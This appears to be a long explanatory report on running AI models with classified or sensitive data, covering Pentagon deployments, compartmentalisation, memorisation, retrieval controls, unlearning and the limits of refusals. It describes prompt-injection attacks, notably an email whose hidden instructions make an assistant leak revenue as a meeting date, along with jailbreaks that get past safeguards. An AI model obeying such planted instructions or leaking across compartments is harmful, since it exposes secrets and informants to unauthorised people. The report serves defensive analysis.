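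William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Manson that the model was "static", meaning that it could read files but not learn from them, so it could not pick up a secret from one user's question and reveal it to another. Ordinary hosted models don't learn from questions while answering them either. The main advantage of the disconnected version is therefore that no record of the question reaches a company that could later use it for training.

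### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a website where its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. The department added Grok, which Starshield AI supplies, and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data.

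The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom versions that staff can set up for repetitive jobs such as travel forms. Pentagon officials intend it for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Level 5 is an upper limit, and staff still may not upload some unclassified documents, as the warning to bomb disposal technicians made clear. Putting a Secret document on GenAI.mil would be a spill, as it would be on an ordinary ChatGPT account, though the spill on GenAI.mil would probably be easier to contain.

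### Claude on the classified networks

Anthropic's Claude was the best-known model on the Pentagon's classified networks until 2026. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, and that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on those networks. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcements, unless it excludes both intelligence agencies' systems and products that were authorised but not known to be in use.

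Anthropic later built the Claude Gov models for national security customers. A person familiar with the models said they could run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic designed them to better understand intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and trained them to refuse less often when handling classified material.

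Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software, including systems from the defence company Palantir, and summarised large amounts of data in readable form. It was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

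Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

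OpenAI announced its own deal for classified military systems within hours. The company said it had sought similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but each replacement needed security reviews and approvals, and staff had to rebuild the work they had set up around Claude. Kahn worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin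 moving off the Anthropic tools then used in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by September 10. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. No official appears to have publicly confirmed that it did. All the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and military operations, had moved months earlier. Maven users now have ChatGPT and Grok.

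Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its replacements, and part of the improvement may come from comparing newer models with an older one. He also argued, more convincingly, that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever its relations with the company, because another developer might soon take the lead. Keeping a second model ready on a disconnected network requires more hardware and another round of approvals, but it would have made this switch much quicker.

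### What the courts have ruled

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. It won the first case and lost the second.

On August 27, 2026, federal judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis" to believe the company would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling does not force the military to keep using Claude. Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) that the Pentagon may reject a vendor's terms but may not use them as a reason to punish the vendor's unrelated business.

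On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

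In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to do so. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

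The sabotage question depends partly on how a disconnected deployment works. Anthropic told the California court that it could not remotely switch off or alter a model already running on the military's classified networks. That is plausible, because Anthropic would need the government's cooperation to install a new version. But any limits Anthropic has trained into the weights stay in the model, and the military can't remove them as easily as it can cut a network connection.

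### What isolation stops

An air gap keeps prompts out of the vendor's logs and training data and away from its reviewers. It also stops an assistant from sending text to an outside website, whether by mistake or in response to hostile instructions. An attack like EchoLeak would be unable to enter by email or send anything out.

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recommend disconnected models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They cite Samsung's leak of source code, which an air gap would have prevented, as an example of what can happen when a provider sees every query.

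Viggh and Tsagaratos also list prompt injection and hidden bias among the risks of cloud models, but an air gap helps less with these. If an analyst imports a foreign web page or a captured document that contains hostile instructions, the model can't send anything to the internet, but it could still leave a warning out of a summary. A biased model will give the same slanted answers on a disconnected network as anywhere else.

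### What isolation does not stop

Insiders have caused some of the worst leaks from disconnected networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the Secret network onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, shared Top Secret material with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, and later received a 15-year prison sentence. A language model could make this kind of theft easier, because someone could have it summarize a thousand reports and leave with a few pages instead of a large download.

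Wrong markings cause problems on any network. If an analyst copies a Secret paragraph without its heading, a colleague may take it for unclassified text and put it into GenAI.mil, even if every gateway works. The opposite mistake, marking a harmless document Secret, keeps it from people who need it. Enforcing need to know when a model searches classified files also requires separation between users, which an air gap does not provide.

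A disconnected network may still have security flaws. In June 2026, news outlets reported that an Anthropic model had found flaws in classified systems. An attacker on the internet can't reach such flaws directly, but an insider or an infected update might. In 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged in an infected USB drive, and the military spent about 14 months removing it. A model that is good at finding flaws could help administrators fix them before attackers exploit them, but a malicious employee could use the same model to look for a way into restricted files.

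"Air gap" can be a loose description, because many classified networks exchange approved files with less secure ones through guards, systems that inspect each file before letting it through. A guard can have faults, and it can't detect every secret in an incorrectly marked document.

### Older models and missing features

Models on restricted networks are usually out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and Microsoft's Top Secret version went live almost 14 months later. Within two weeks, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-4o. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported that the models government customers could already get through Amazon were two versions of Claude 3, which were more than a year old by then.

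Deployment can be slow on unclassified systems too. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff did not get access until the end of August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release.

Slow updates can also leave security problems in place. Anthropic deployed a new detector on the public version of Claude Fable 5 within weeks of Amazon's jailbreak. A disconnected copy would have kept the old detector until someone carried in a replacement and an official approved it. This delay is less dangerous than it would be on the internet, because an attacker would have needed access to the classified network to exploit it.

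The features that staff miss most may be connections to other software. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil did not let other programs call its models, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let the official build agents. Other users may be able to build them, since a photograph in the same article shows GenAI.mil staff teaching sailors to do so in July. The time saving is one person's estimate, but if a public tool is even nearly that much faster, staff will be tempted to use it for work documents, as the acting head of CISA reportedly did with ChatGPT.

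### British, NATO and French systems

Many of the leading models and cloud companies are American, which is a further problem for allied governments. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a disconnected cloud that keeps its data in Britain. NATO ordered a similar Google system that November for its analysis and training centre in Poland. NATO's 32 members each grant security clearances to their own citizens, so the alliance can't use the American rule that only US citizens may maintain a Secret system. NATO also has to track which countries may see each document.

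France relies more on a domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI to use the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry also has a classified supercomputer near Paris that is not connected to the internet, although it runs on American chips.

These choices matter if the US government restricts foreign access to a model again, as it did in June 2026. It could not remotely switch off a copy already running on a disconnected British network, but it could stop the vendor from supplying the next version. Such an order would affect the French ministry less, because Mistral can keep supplying new weights from Paris. However, the ministry has fewer models to choose from and still depends on the United States for new chips.

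## Keeping secrets apart inside one system

An air gap keeps outsiders off a classified network, but the people on it aren't allowed to see everything either. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances can sit at neighbouring desks and still be barred from each other's files. Agencies divide their most sensitive work into compartments, groups of files that only named people may open, and the need-to-know rule still applies within each compartment. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. *Contextual Candour* (2026), which proposes a way to control what models disclose, notes that HIPAA requires hospitals to limit each job role to the health information its duties need.

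Suppose an analyst works on project A, which tracks cargo ships by satellite, and asks an assistant what the agency knows about a freighter. Project A's files list the ports the freighter has visited. An informant in the crew has told project B that it is carrying missile parts. Both sets of files are Top Secret, and the analyst is not cleared for project B. A correct answer lists the ports and gives no hint of the cargo or the informant.

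### The rule against writing down

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, turned the handling rules for secret papers into mathematics for the US Air Force. In their model, every user and every file has a label made up of a level *L* and a set of compartments *C*. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's compartments:

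(*L*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *C*₂) if *L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂

Users may read a file only if their label dominates the file's label, which prevents them from reading above their level. They may write to a file only if the file's label dominates theirs, which prevents them from writing below it. The second rule is inconvenient because an analyst logged in at Top Secret can't write an unclassified memo without starting a separate session. Bell and LaPadula needed the rule because a malicious program running with the analyst's permissions could read a secret file and copy it somewhere public. An assistant that obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email creates the same danger.

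A model trained on *n* files has in effect read all of them, so the cautious label for it is the highest level and every compartment among them:

(max(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ), *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ)

If the model then answers someone with a lower label, it may be "writing down", or passing information to a lower security level. An administrator can't prevent this by locking project B's part of the weights, because the same weights also serve every other subject.

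This label assumes the worst because nobody can try every question to check what the model might reveal, although one memo among a million may leave nothing recoverable. A model trained on files from 50 compartments would therefore be open only to people cleared for all 50, and there may be no such people.

### What models retain from sensitive text

Whether the pessimism is justified depends on how much a model memorises. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's contact details. Another team that year used simple probes on BERT, a small model they had trained on hospital notes, and did not recover meaningful patient information. Later models are much larger and write long passages, whereas BERT filled in missing words.

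Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose diseases. The models reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of a record at rates between 2% and 30%. They also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information (PHI). The researchers read 200 outputs and found 98 more cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details, that standard definitions of PHI don't cover.

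Memorisation increased with model size. For one family of medical models tested on clinical guidelines, the 30-token memorisation rate was about 10% with 7 billion parameters and 22% with 70 billion. Leading commercial models are probably larger still, which is a bad sign for anyone planning to train one on secrets.

These tests favour an attacker who already has part of the record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, asked what someone could extract with less. They further trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 378,035 identifiable family-medicine notes about 26,948 patients. They then gave it varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

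Prompts with public facts such as age, occupation and number of children produced almost no copied text, and the model's guesses about sensitive diagnoses were no better than chance. When the prompt contained a patient's name, date of birth, latest appointment date, doctor and practice, the model copied training text in 95.9% of its notes, drawing on an average of 2.81 of the patient's records each time. Billing clerks and anyone who sees an appointment reminder know all five of these facts.

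Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients whose notes were in the training data with matched patients whose notes were not, to find out whether the model was revealing a diagnosis or just guessing from age and sex. They scored the model by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the appointment details, it reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. An AUROC of 0.91 means that when one patient has had an abortion and another has not, the model ranks the first as more likely to have had one 91% of the time, not that 91% of its statements about abortion are true.

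The experiment was designed to find an upper bound on harm, and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The copying figure also overstates the harm, because 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain". Even so, the finding applies worryingly well to an intelligence agency. An outsider knows little about project B, but the analyst on project A knows the freighter's name, its owner and the dates of its voyages, which are comparable to a patient's appointment details.

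### Checking permissions before retrieval

The safest way to answer the analyst is to train the model on neither project's files and have a search program supply what it needs. The program checks the analyst's label first, searches only project A's files and passes the relevant passages to the model. The model lists the ports and cannot mention the informant, because it has never received any text about one. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that several companies already sell such systems to US agencies, and that these often delete questions and answers when a session ends.

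The program should exclude project B's files before it searches. If it searches everything and removes those files afterwards, the analyst may get a message that three results are unavailable, which reveals that another project is interested in the freighter. The program has to behave as though the forbidden files did not exist. This creates another risk, because the analyst may conclude that the freighter is harmless and send an inspector aboard.

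Checking only the permissions of the person who asks is not enough when someone else will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains hidden instructions for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure of $7 million in her files and writes "how about 7th May?" Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

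Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that the assistant should retrieve only what every participant is allowed to read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to share more. This would stop the attack without anyone having to detect the hidden text. It would also make the assistant less useful, because a reply to an outsider could draw on hardly any internal files.

Permission-checked retrieval guarantees that a model can't leak documents it doesn't receive, provided that the permissions are correct and the model's training data contained none of the same secrets. It can't guarantee that the model won't infer secrets from documents it is permitted to see. *Contextual Candour* argues that controlling sources is insufficient because models reach conclusions that appear in none of them. For example, a good model might work out from the freighter's route and public trade records that the ship carries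 missile parts. That would be a compilation problem rather than a leak from project B, and a good human analyst might reach the same conclusion.

*Contextual Candour* also criticises most systems for either disclosing information fully or withholding it, and proposes answers that become less specific as the user's authorisation falls. Intelligence agencies already do something similar by hand. A report may include a less sensitive version below a "tear line", which recipients can pass on without the rest. For the freighter, that version might say only that inspectors should take precautions. A model writing that version would have to read the informant's report first, and one detail carried over from it could identify the informant. No one can guarantee that the model will leave out every such detail, so a person should approve the text before it leaves project B.

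### A model for each group of readers

Retrieval supplies facts, but further training can teach a model an agency's vocabulary, report formats and habits of analysis. To keep this training safe, Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule that lets a person use a trained model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. Their proof is that the user was already entitled to read anything the model might reveal from those documents.

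The hard part is choosing the documents. Suppose an office has 100 general files, 600 from project A and 300 from project B. Of its four analysts, two are cleared for both projects, one only for A and one only for B.

| Files used in training | Analysts who may use the model | Files × analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 general | 4 | 400 |
| 700 general and A | 3 | 2,100 |
| 400 general and B | 3 | 1,200 |
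| All 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

Each row is a biclique, a set of people and a set of files that all of them may read. Finding the biclique with the largest product of people and files is computationally hard for a big organisation, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each distinct access list in the file system, collect all the files that everyone on it can read, add any other users who can read all those files, and compare the results. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own files.

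Here the best model is trained on the general files and project A's files. The freighter analyst may use it, and it contains nothing about the informant, but the analyst who works only on project B has no model to use. The access lists must also be correct at the time of training and stay correct afterwards. If someone later restricts one of the 700 files to fewer people, the office has to withdraw the model from those who lost access or retrain it without that file.

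Add-on weights, often called adapters, let an organization keep projects separate without training a full model for each one. The large shared model stays fixed, and training on project A's files changes only a small set of numbers that the computer loads when someone from project A logs in. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes two such systems. AdapterSwap has an adapter for each access level and combines them as needed, while PermissionedLLMs has one for each domain, a group of records that require the same credentials.

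An agency with 20 projects would need 2²⁰ − 1 complete models, or just over a million, to cover every possible combination of clearances. It would need only 20 adapters if they worked well in combination, though *Permit* (2026) notes that maintaining separate modules takes substantially more work as the number of roles, levels and domains grows. Adapters guarantee separation nearly as well as separate models do, because the analyst's session never loads project B's adapter. The guarantee fails if the shared model has learned project B's secrets, or if two sessions share memory that they should not.

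Several researchers have tried to avoid this overhead by having one model enforce the boundaries itself. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about permission labels before it answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal calculations, after finding that the same question produces distinguishable patterns under different permissions. Both could make a system more convenient, but project B's secrets remain in the weights of the model that answers the freighter analyst, and only learned behaviour stops the model from revealing them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cautions that models may seem to respect access boundaries but fail on real data or detailed policies.

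A compromise is to lock part of a model with a secret key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes published weights that work as an ordinary model without the key and as a more knowledgeable one with it. The developers train both versions on public data, then train only the keyed version on private data. This is attractive to a company that wants to publish a model and sell an expert version. It is risky for classified files, because everyone who downloads the weights also has the secrets in some scrambled form, and an agency can't recall them if somebody breaks the lock or leaks the key.

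### Removing secrets before or after training

If an agency wants one model for everybody, it can try to delete the secrets from the data before training. The best recent evidence on this approach comes from a 2025 study in which researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models contained little knowledge of the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the removal had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use the information when someone put it in a prompt.

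Filtering therefore works well for text that the filter catches, but it has to catch every copy. Deleting project B's own files is easy, but someone may have copied a sentence about the informant into a general briefing. Doctors, too, often copy text from one visit's note into the next. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes cleaning a collection of German clinical letters with search patterns, repeated passes by a language model and manual checks. Even those steps might not remove the kind of detail that Li and colleagues found outside the definitions of PHI. Filtering also doesn't help the people on project B, who wanted a model that knew their files.

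Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. A typical method adjusts the weights so that the model does worse on the unwanted text while its answers on other subjects stay the same. The model may then answer that it has no information on the unwanted subject, but that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In work presented in 2025, researchers tested models that had kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Storing the weights less precisely, at 4 bits each, raised that to 83%. People often compress models this way to save memory, so an agency could undo its own unlearning by accident.

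A more promising method, also from 2025, trains a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it is less likely to inherit information that the model retains but does not reveal. In small experiments, the copy was as robust as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and the method used 60–80% of the computation. The result is still experimental and does not prove that any particular secret has been removed. Ordinary further training is much less effective. Li and colleagues found that medical models retained up to 87% of what they had memorised after being trained for a new task.

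If an agency accidentally trains a model on project B's files, its only dependable option is to restore a copy of the weights from before the mistake.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that puts a mathematical limit on what training can reveal. The training program limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way without that example. For two collections of data *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible results, the training method *M* must satisfy:

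Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one example, and δ is a tiny allowance for that limit failing. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's tests detected no memorised training text, but the noise weakened the model, which performed about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

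Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2 means that including one sequence can make any result at most *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely. This is useful protection for a passage that appears once, but the limit for a group of sequences grows with the group's size. If ten sequences mention the informant, the combined ε is 20 and the factor is *e*²⁰, about 485 million, which is no practical protection. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection for company data, where sensitive information often appears in many related records. They add that enough noise to protect the whole group would make the model nearly useless.

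For the freighter analyst, the result depends on how many of project B's documents mention the ship. A single mention would probably stay hidden. If the ship was the subject of weekly reports, a model that learned anything useful from project B would probably have learned about the cargo too. Differential privacy suits a hospital that wants to learn general patterns from many patients better than an agency that wants to protect one well-documented operation.

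### Memory, summaries and labels that travel

An assistant can also leak project B's secrets without being trained on them. Suppose a colleague cleared for both projects asks for a summary of everything on the freighter. The assistant is allowed to read both sets of files, and it saves the note "carries missile parts, source in crew" in the team's shared memory. The next morning, the analyst from project A asks about the ship. The search program correctly excludes project B's files but finds the note, because it is a new document with none of their restrictions.

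Label tracking prevents this by applying the Bell–LaPadula rule to everything the assistant produces. Every summary, saved note or message gets the combined label of everything that went into the session. The note would be labeled with both compartments, so the analyst's session could not load it. Search queries sent to other programs, cached calculations and logs must be labeled the same way.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks where data comes from as an assistant works. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before reading any untrusted text, and checks a policy before each action. In a standard test, an assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant. Bhatt and colleagues object that the meeting-date attack would still succeed and that disguised messages can defeat CaMeL's policies.

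Their objection is convincing against any system that checks the output for sensitive content, because "7th May" looks harmless. It is weaker against a system that labels the whole reply based only on what the model read. Such a system would refuse to send Bob the date because the model had read the revenue file.

The drawback of this caution is that labels only go up. If the colleague opens one file from project B in the morning, every later message from that session is restricted to people cleared for B, even if the message has nothing to do with the project. Starting a new session for each task helps. For cases where a label still needs to be lowered, Bell and LaPadula allowed "trusted" users and programs to lower it. In most agencies, a person does this after reviewing the text.

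To share the harmless half of the freighter summary, it is safer for a reviewer to have the assistant write a new summary from project A's files alone than to delete the sentences about the cargo. After the deletion, the remaining text might still describe the ship as "high priority" for a reason that isn't in project A's files.

### The Pentagon's plans for training on secrets

In early 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the account, which came from one unnamed defence official. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance.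 Officials first wanted to see how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

The models the Defense Department reportedly plans to train might learn from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, unlike the static models already on classified networks, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes separate models for military use, so the plan would not put secrets into the public ChatGPT or Grok.

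The Pentagon's public statements are less specific. In a memo of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered components of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to open their data to "AI exploitation" and list their data holdings at every classification level (Department of War, 2026). He authorised the department's chief AI office to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also promised AI models for staff at all classification levels, but the memo does not mention training them on classified data.

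Hegseth was blunter in a speech that month. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and he included intelligence data. Agencies have sometimes kept files from each other for bad reasons, but a compartment that protects an informant looks much like hoarding from the outside. The memo's reference to a valid purpose still allows some need-to-know limits. Their extent depends on whether the office accepts the risk of exposing a source as a good reason to refuse to share data.

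No official appears to have publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department expanded its classified AI work to eight companies in May. This is evidence of wider use, not of training. In September Vincent wrote of "military-tuned" models, but a company can tune a model for the military using unclassified manuals.

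Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond has a commercial reason to prefer retrieval, since he now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for retrieval systems, but the experiments on medical notes support him. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma more neutrally, saying that a model that learns too little can't do its job, and one that learns enough to do it "knows too much".

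*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) raised a further objection before the plan became public. Attackers can extract training data from a model's answers without having its weights, and if a military model is built on a commercial one, they can practise on the public version. The paper concludes that military AI may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. A closed network would stop most such attackers from querying the military version, but not an insider who is authorised to use it.

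The plan could still be compatible with compartments if each model learned only from one compartment, or only from files that all its users are allowed to read. For example, a model that recognises vehicles in Secret satellite images would break no rule if everyone on the team using it were cleared to see all those images. It is unclear from the reports whether the Pentagon intends to build models restricted in this way or a single model for many users.

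Hegseth's memo gives agencies a practical reason not to train models on their secrets, though probably unintentionally. It requires vendors to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. An agency that trains models on its secrets has to repeat the training and the leak tests with every replacement, whereas one that uses retrieval can connect the new model to the same library of files.

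## What a model's refusals can and cannot guarantee

An agency that never gives a model a project's files can guarantee that the model will not quote them. If it instead trains the model on those files and then trains it to refuse questions about them, it can only report how often the refusals worked in tests.

A guarantee is a bound on failure that holds for every input of a stated kind. If *X* is the set of inputs it covers and *b* is the highest chance of failure it allows, then:

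Pr(failure on *x*) ≤ *b* for every *x* in *X*

A guarantee can allow a small, calculated amount of leakage, as differential privacy does. It can also depend on assumptions, as permission-checked retrieval depends on the permissions being correct.

A failure rate is an average over the tested inputs. If a model reveals something it should have withheld in 1 of every 1,000 tests, each question might have a 0.1% chance of getting through, or one question might always get through and the other 999 never. The average is the same, but someone who wants the secret will look for the question that always works. Nobody can test every possible prompt, and nobody appears to have proved a useful bound for a large language model's refusals, so all the published evidence consists of failure rates.

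### What each protection can check

| Protection | Facts about the user | Facts about the text | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whatever the user writes or the operator adds to the input | The conversation | Nothing |
| Detector | Usually the same, though some monitoring covers past conversations | The conversation, sometimes the model's internal calculations | Nothing |
| Access check | Verified identity, citizenship, clearance or employer | Labels only | People without permission get no access, if the records are right |
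| Isolation | Whether the person can reach the network | None | No text leaves over the internet |

Refusals and detectors are based on the text of a request, with little reliable information about the person who sent it. Access checks, such as a login system, can confirm that an engineer is American but can't detect that the engineer's latest question describes a missile seeker.

### The compliance argument

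Just Security sets out most of an argument that refusals cannot ensure compliance with export law. In full, it runs:

1. Whether a reply is lawful depends on facts the model can't see, such as the recipient's citizenship and whether the information is already public.
2. Users can lie about the facts they are asked for.
3. Refusals sometimes fail even when the model has all the facts it needs.
4. A provider can owe a civil penalty for an export it did not intend.

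A provider that relies on refusals alone will therefore break the law sooner or later.

The first premise is true of most technical data, since the same text can be lawful for one reader and unlawful for another. But the missing facts would not matter if the model refused every question on a controlled subject. Blanket refusal is unworkable for aerospace or chips, where most questions are legitimate. It is more practical for nuclear weapons design, because hardly anyone using a public chatbot has permission to receive Restricted Data, whatever their nationality.

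The second premise is weaker, because a provider can check some facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company exempts some customers from its real-time detectors after staff review the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. A liar would have to deceive those staff or misuse a vetted customer's account, and the company pays outside firms to watch for stolen access keys. This vetting works for a limited number of organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of the general public in June 2026, so it shut down two models for everyone.

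The evidence for the third premise is very strong. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found ways to override the safeguards of every system it tested. One method is to disguise the request. The premise holds even without a skilled attacker, since the Law Reform Institute's testers obtained what was likely technical data by asking plain questions.

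The fourth premise is less settled, because Just Security treats civil export liability as strict but the appeals court in the Stagg case left the question open. Some export rules do depend on knowledge. According to CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, the EAR forbid the export of any American item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it would support a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A provider that explains an ordinary industrial pump to a stranger has not broken that rule just because the stranger secretly works on a weapon. For listed technology, though, a provider would be unwise to rely on ignorance as a defence. Hospitals are in a similar position, because the lowest tier of HIPAA fines covers violations that the organisation did not know about and could not reasonably have discovered.

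With these qualifications, the argument succeeds against a provider that uses refusals as its only protection. It does not show that refusals are useless.

### Refusals as reasonable care

A provider could reply that regulators seldom expect perfection. Under its penalty guidelines, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security considers the quality of a company's compliance programme, which could include a model that refuses obvious requests for weapons data. Just Security accepts that no filter will be perfect and recommends looser expectations for ordinary dual-use items. Neither export agency appears to have said how much credit a provider would get for refusals.

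Anthropic takes a similar view of its own safety policy, which requires protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its safeguards report, the company says this doesn't mean protections must be 100% effective. Instead, it identifies the most likely paths to harm and puts significant obstacles in them. A regulator isn't bound by this interpretation, but might well reason the same way about a catastrophe that would take weeks of guidance to cause.

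There is some evidence that such obstacles discourage casual misuse. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by detectors. Of the 339 people who got past the detectors on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

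For controlled information, however, the 339 matter more than the four, because a single answer can be an unlicensed export and a single sentence can identify an informant. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. The challenge also used an earlier version of the detectors than the one Anthropic put into service.

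Refusals probably do the most good with honest users. An engineer who didn't realise that a question touched on technical data may stop and ask the export office. Someone determined to get the answer will respond to a refusal by trying again.

### A thousand tries

If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting a forbidden answer and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

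1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

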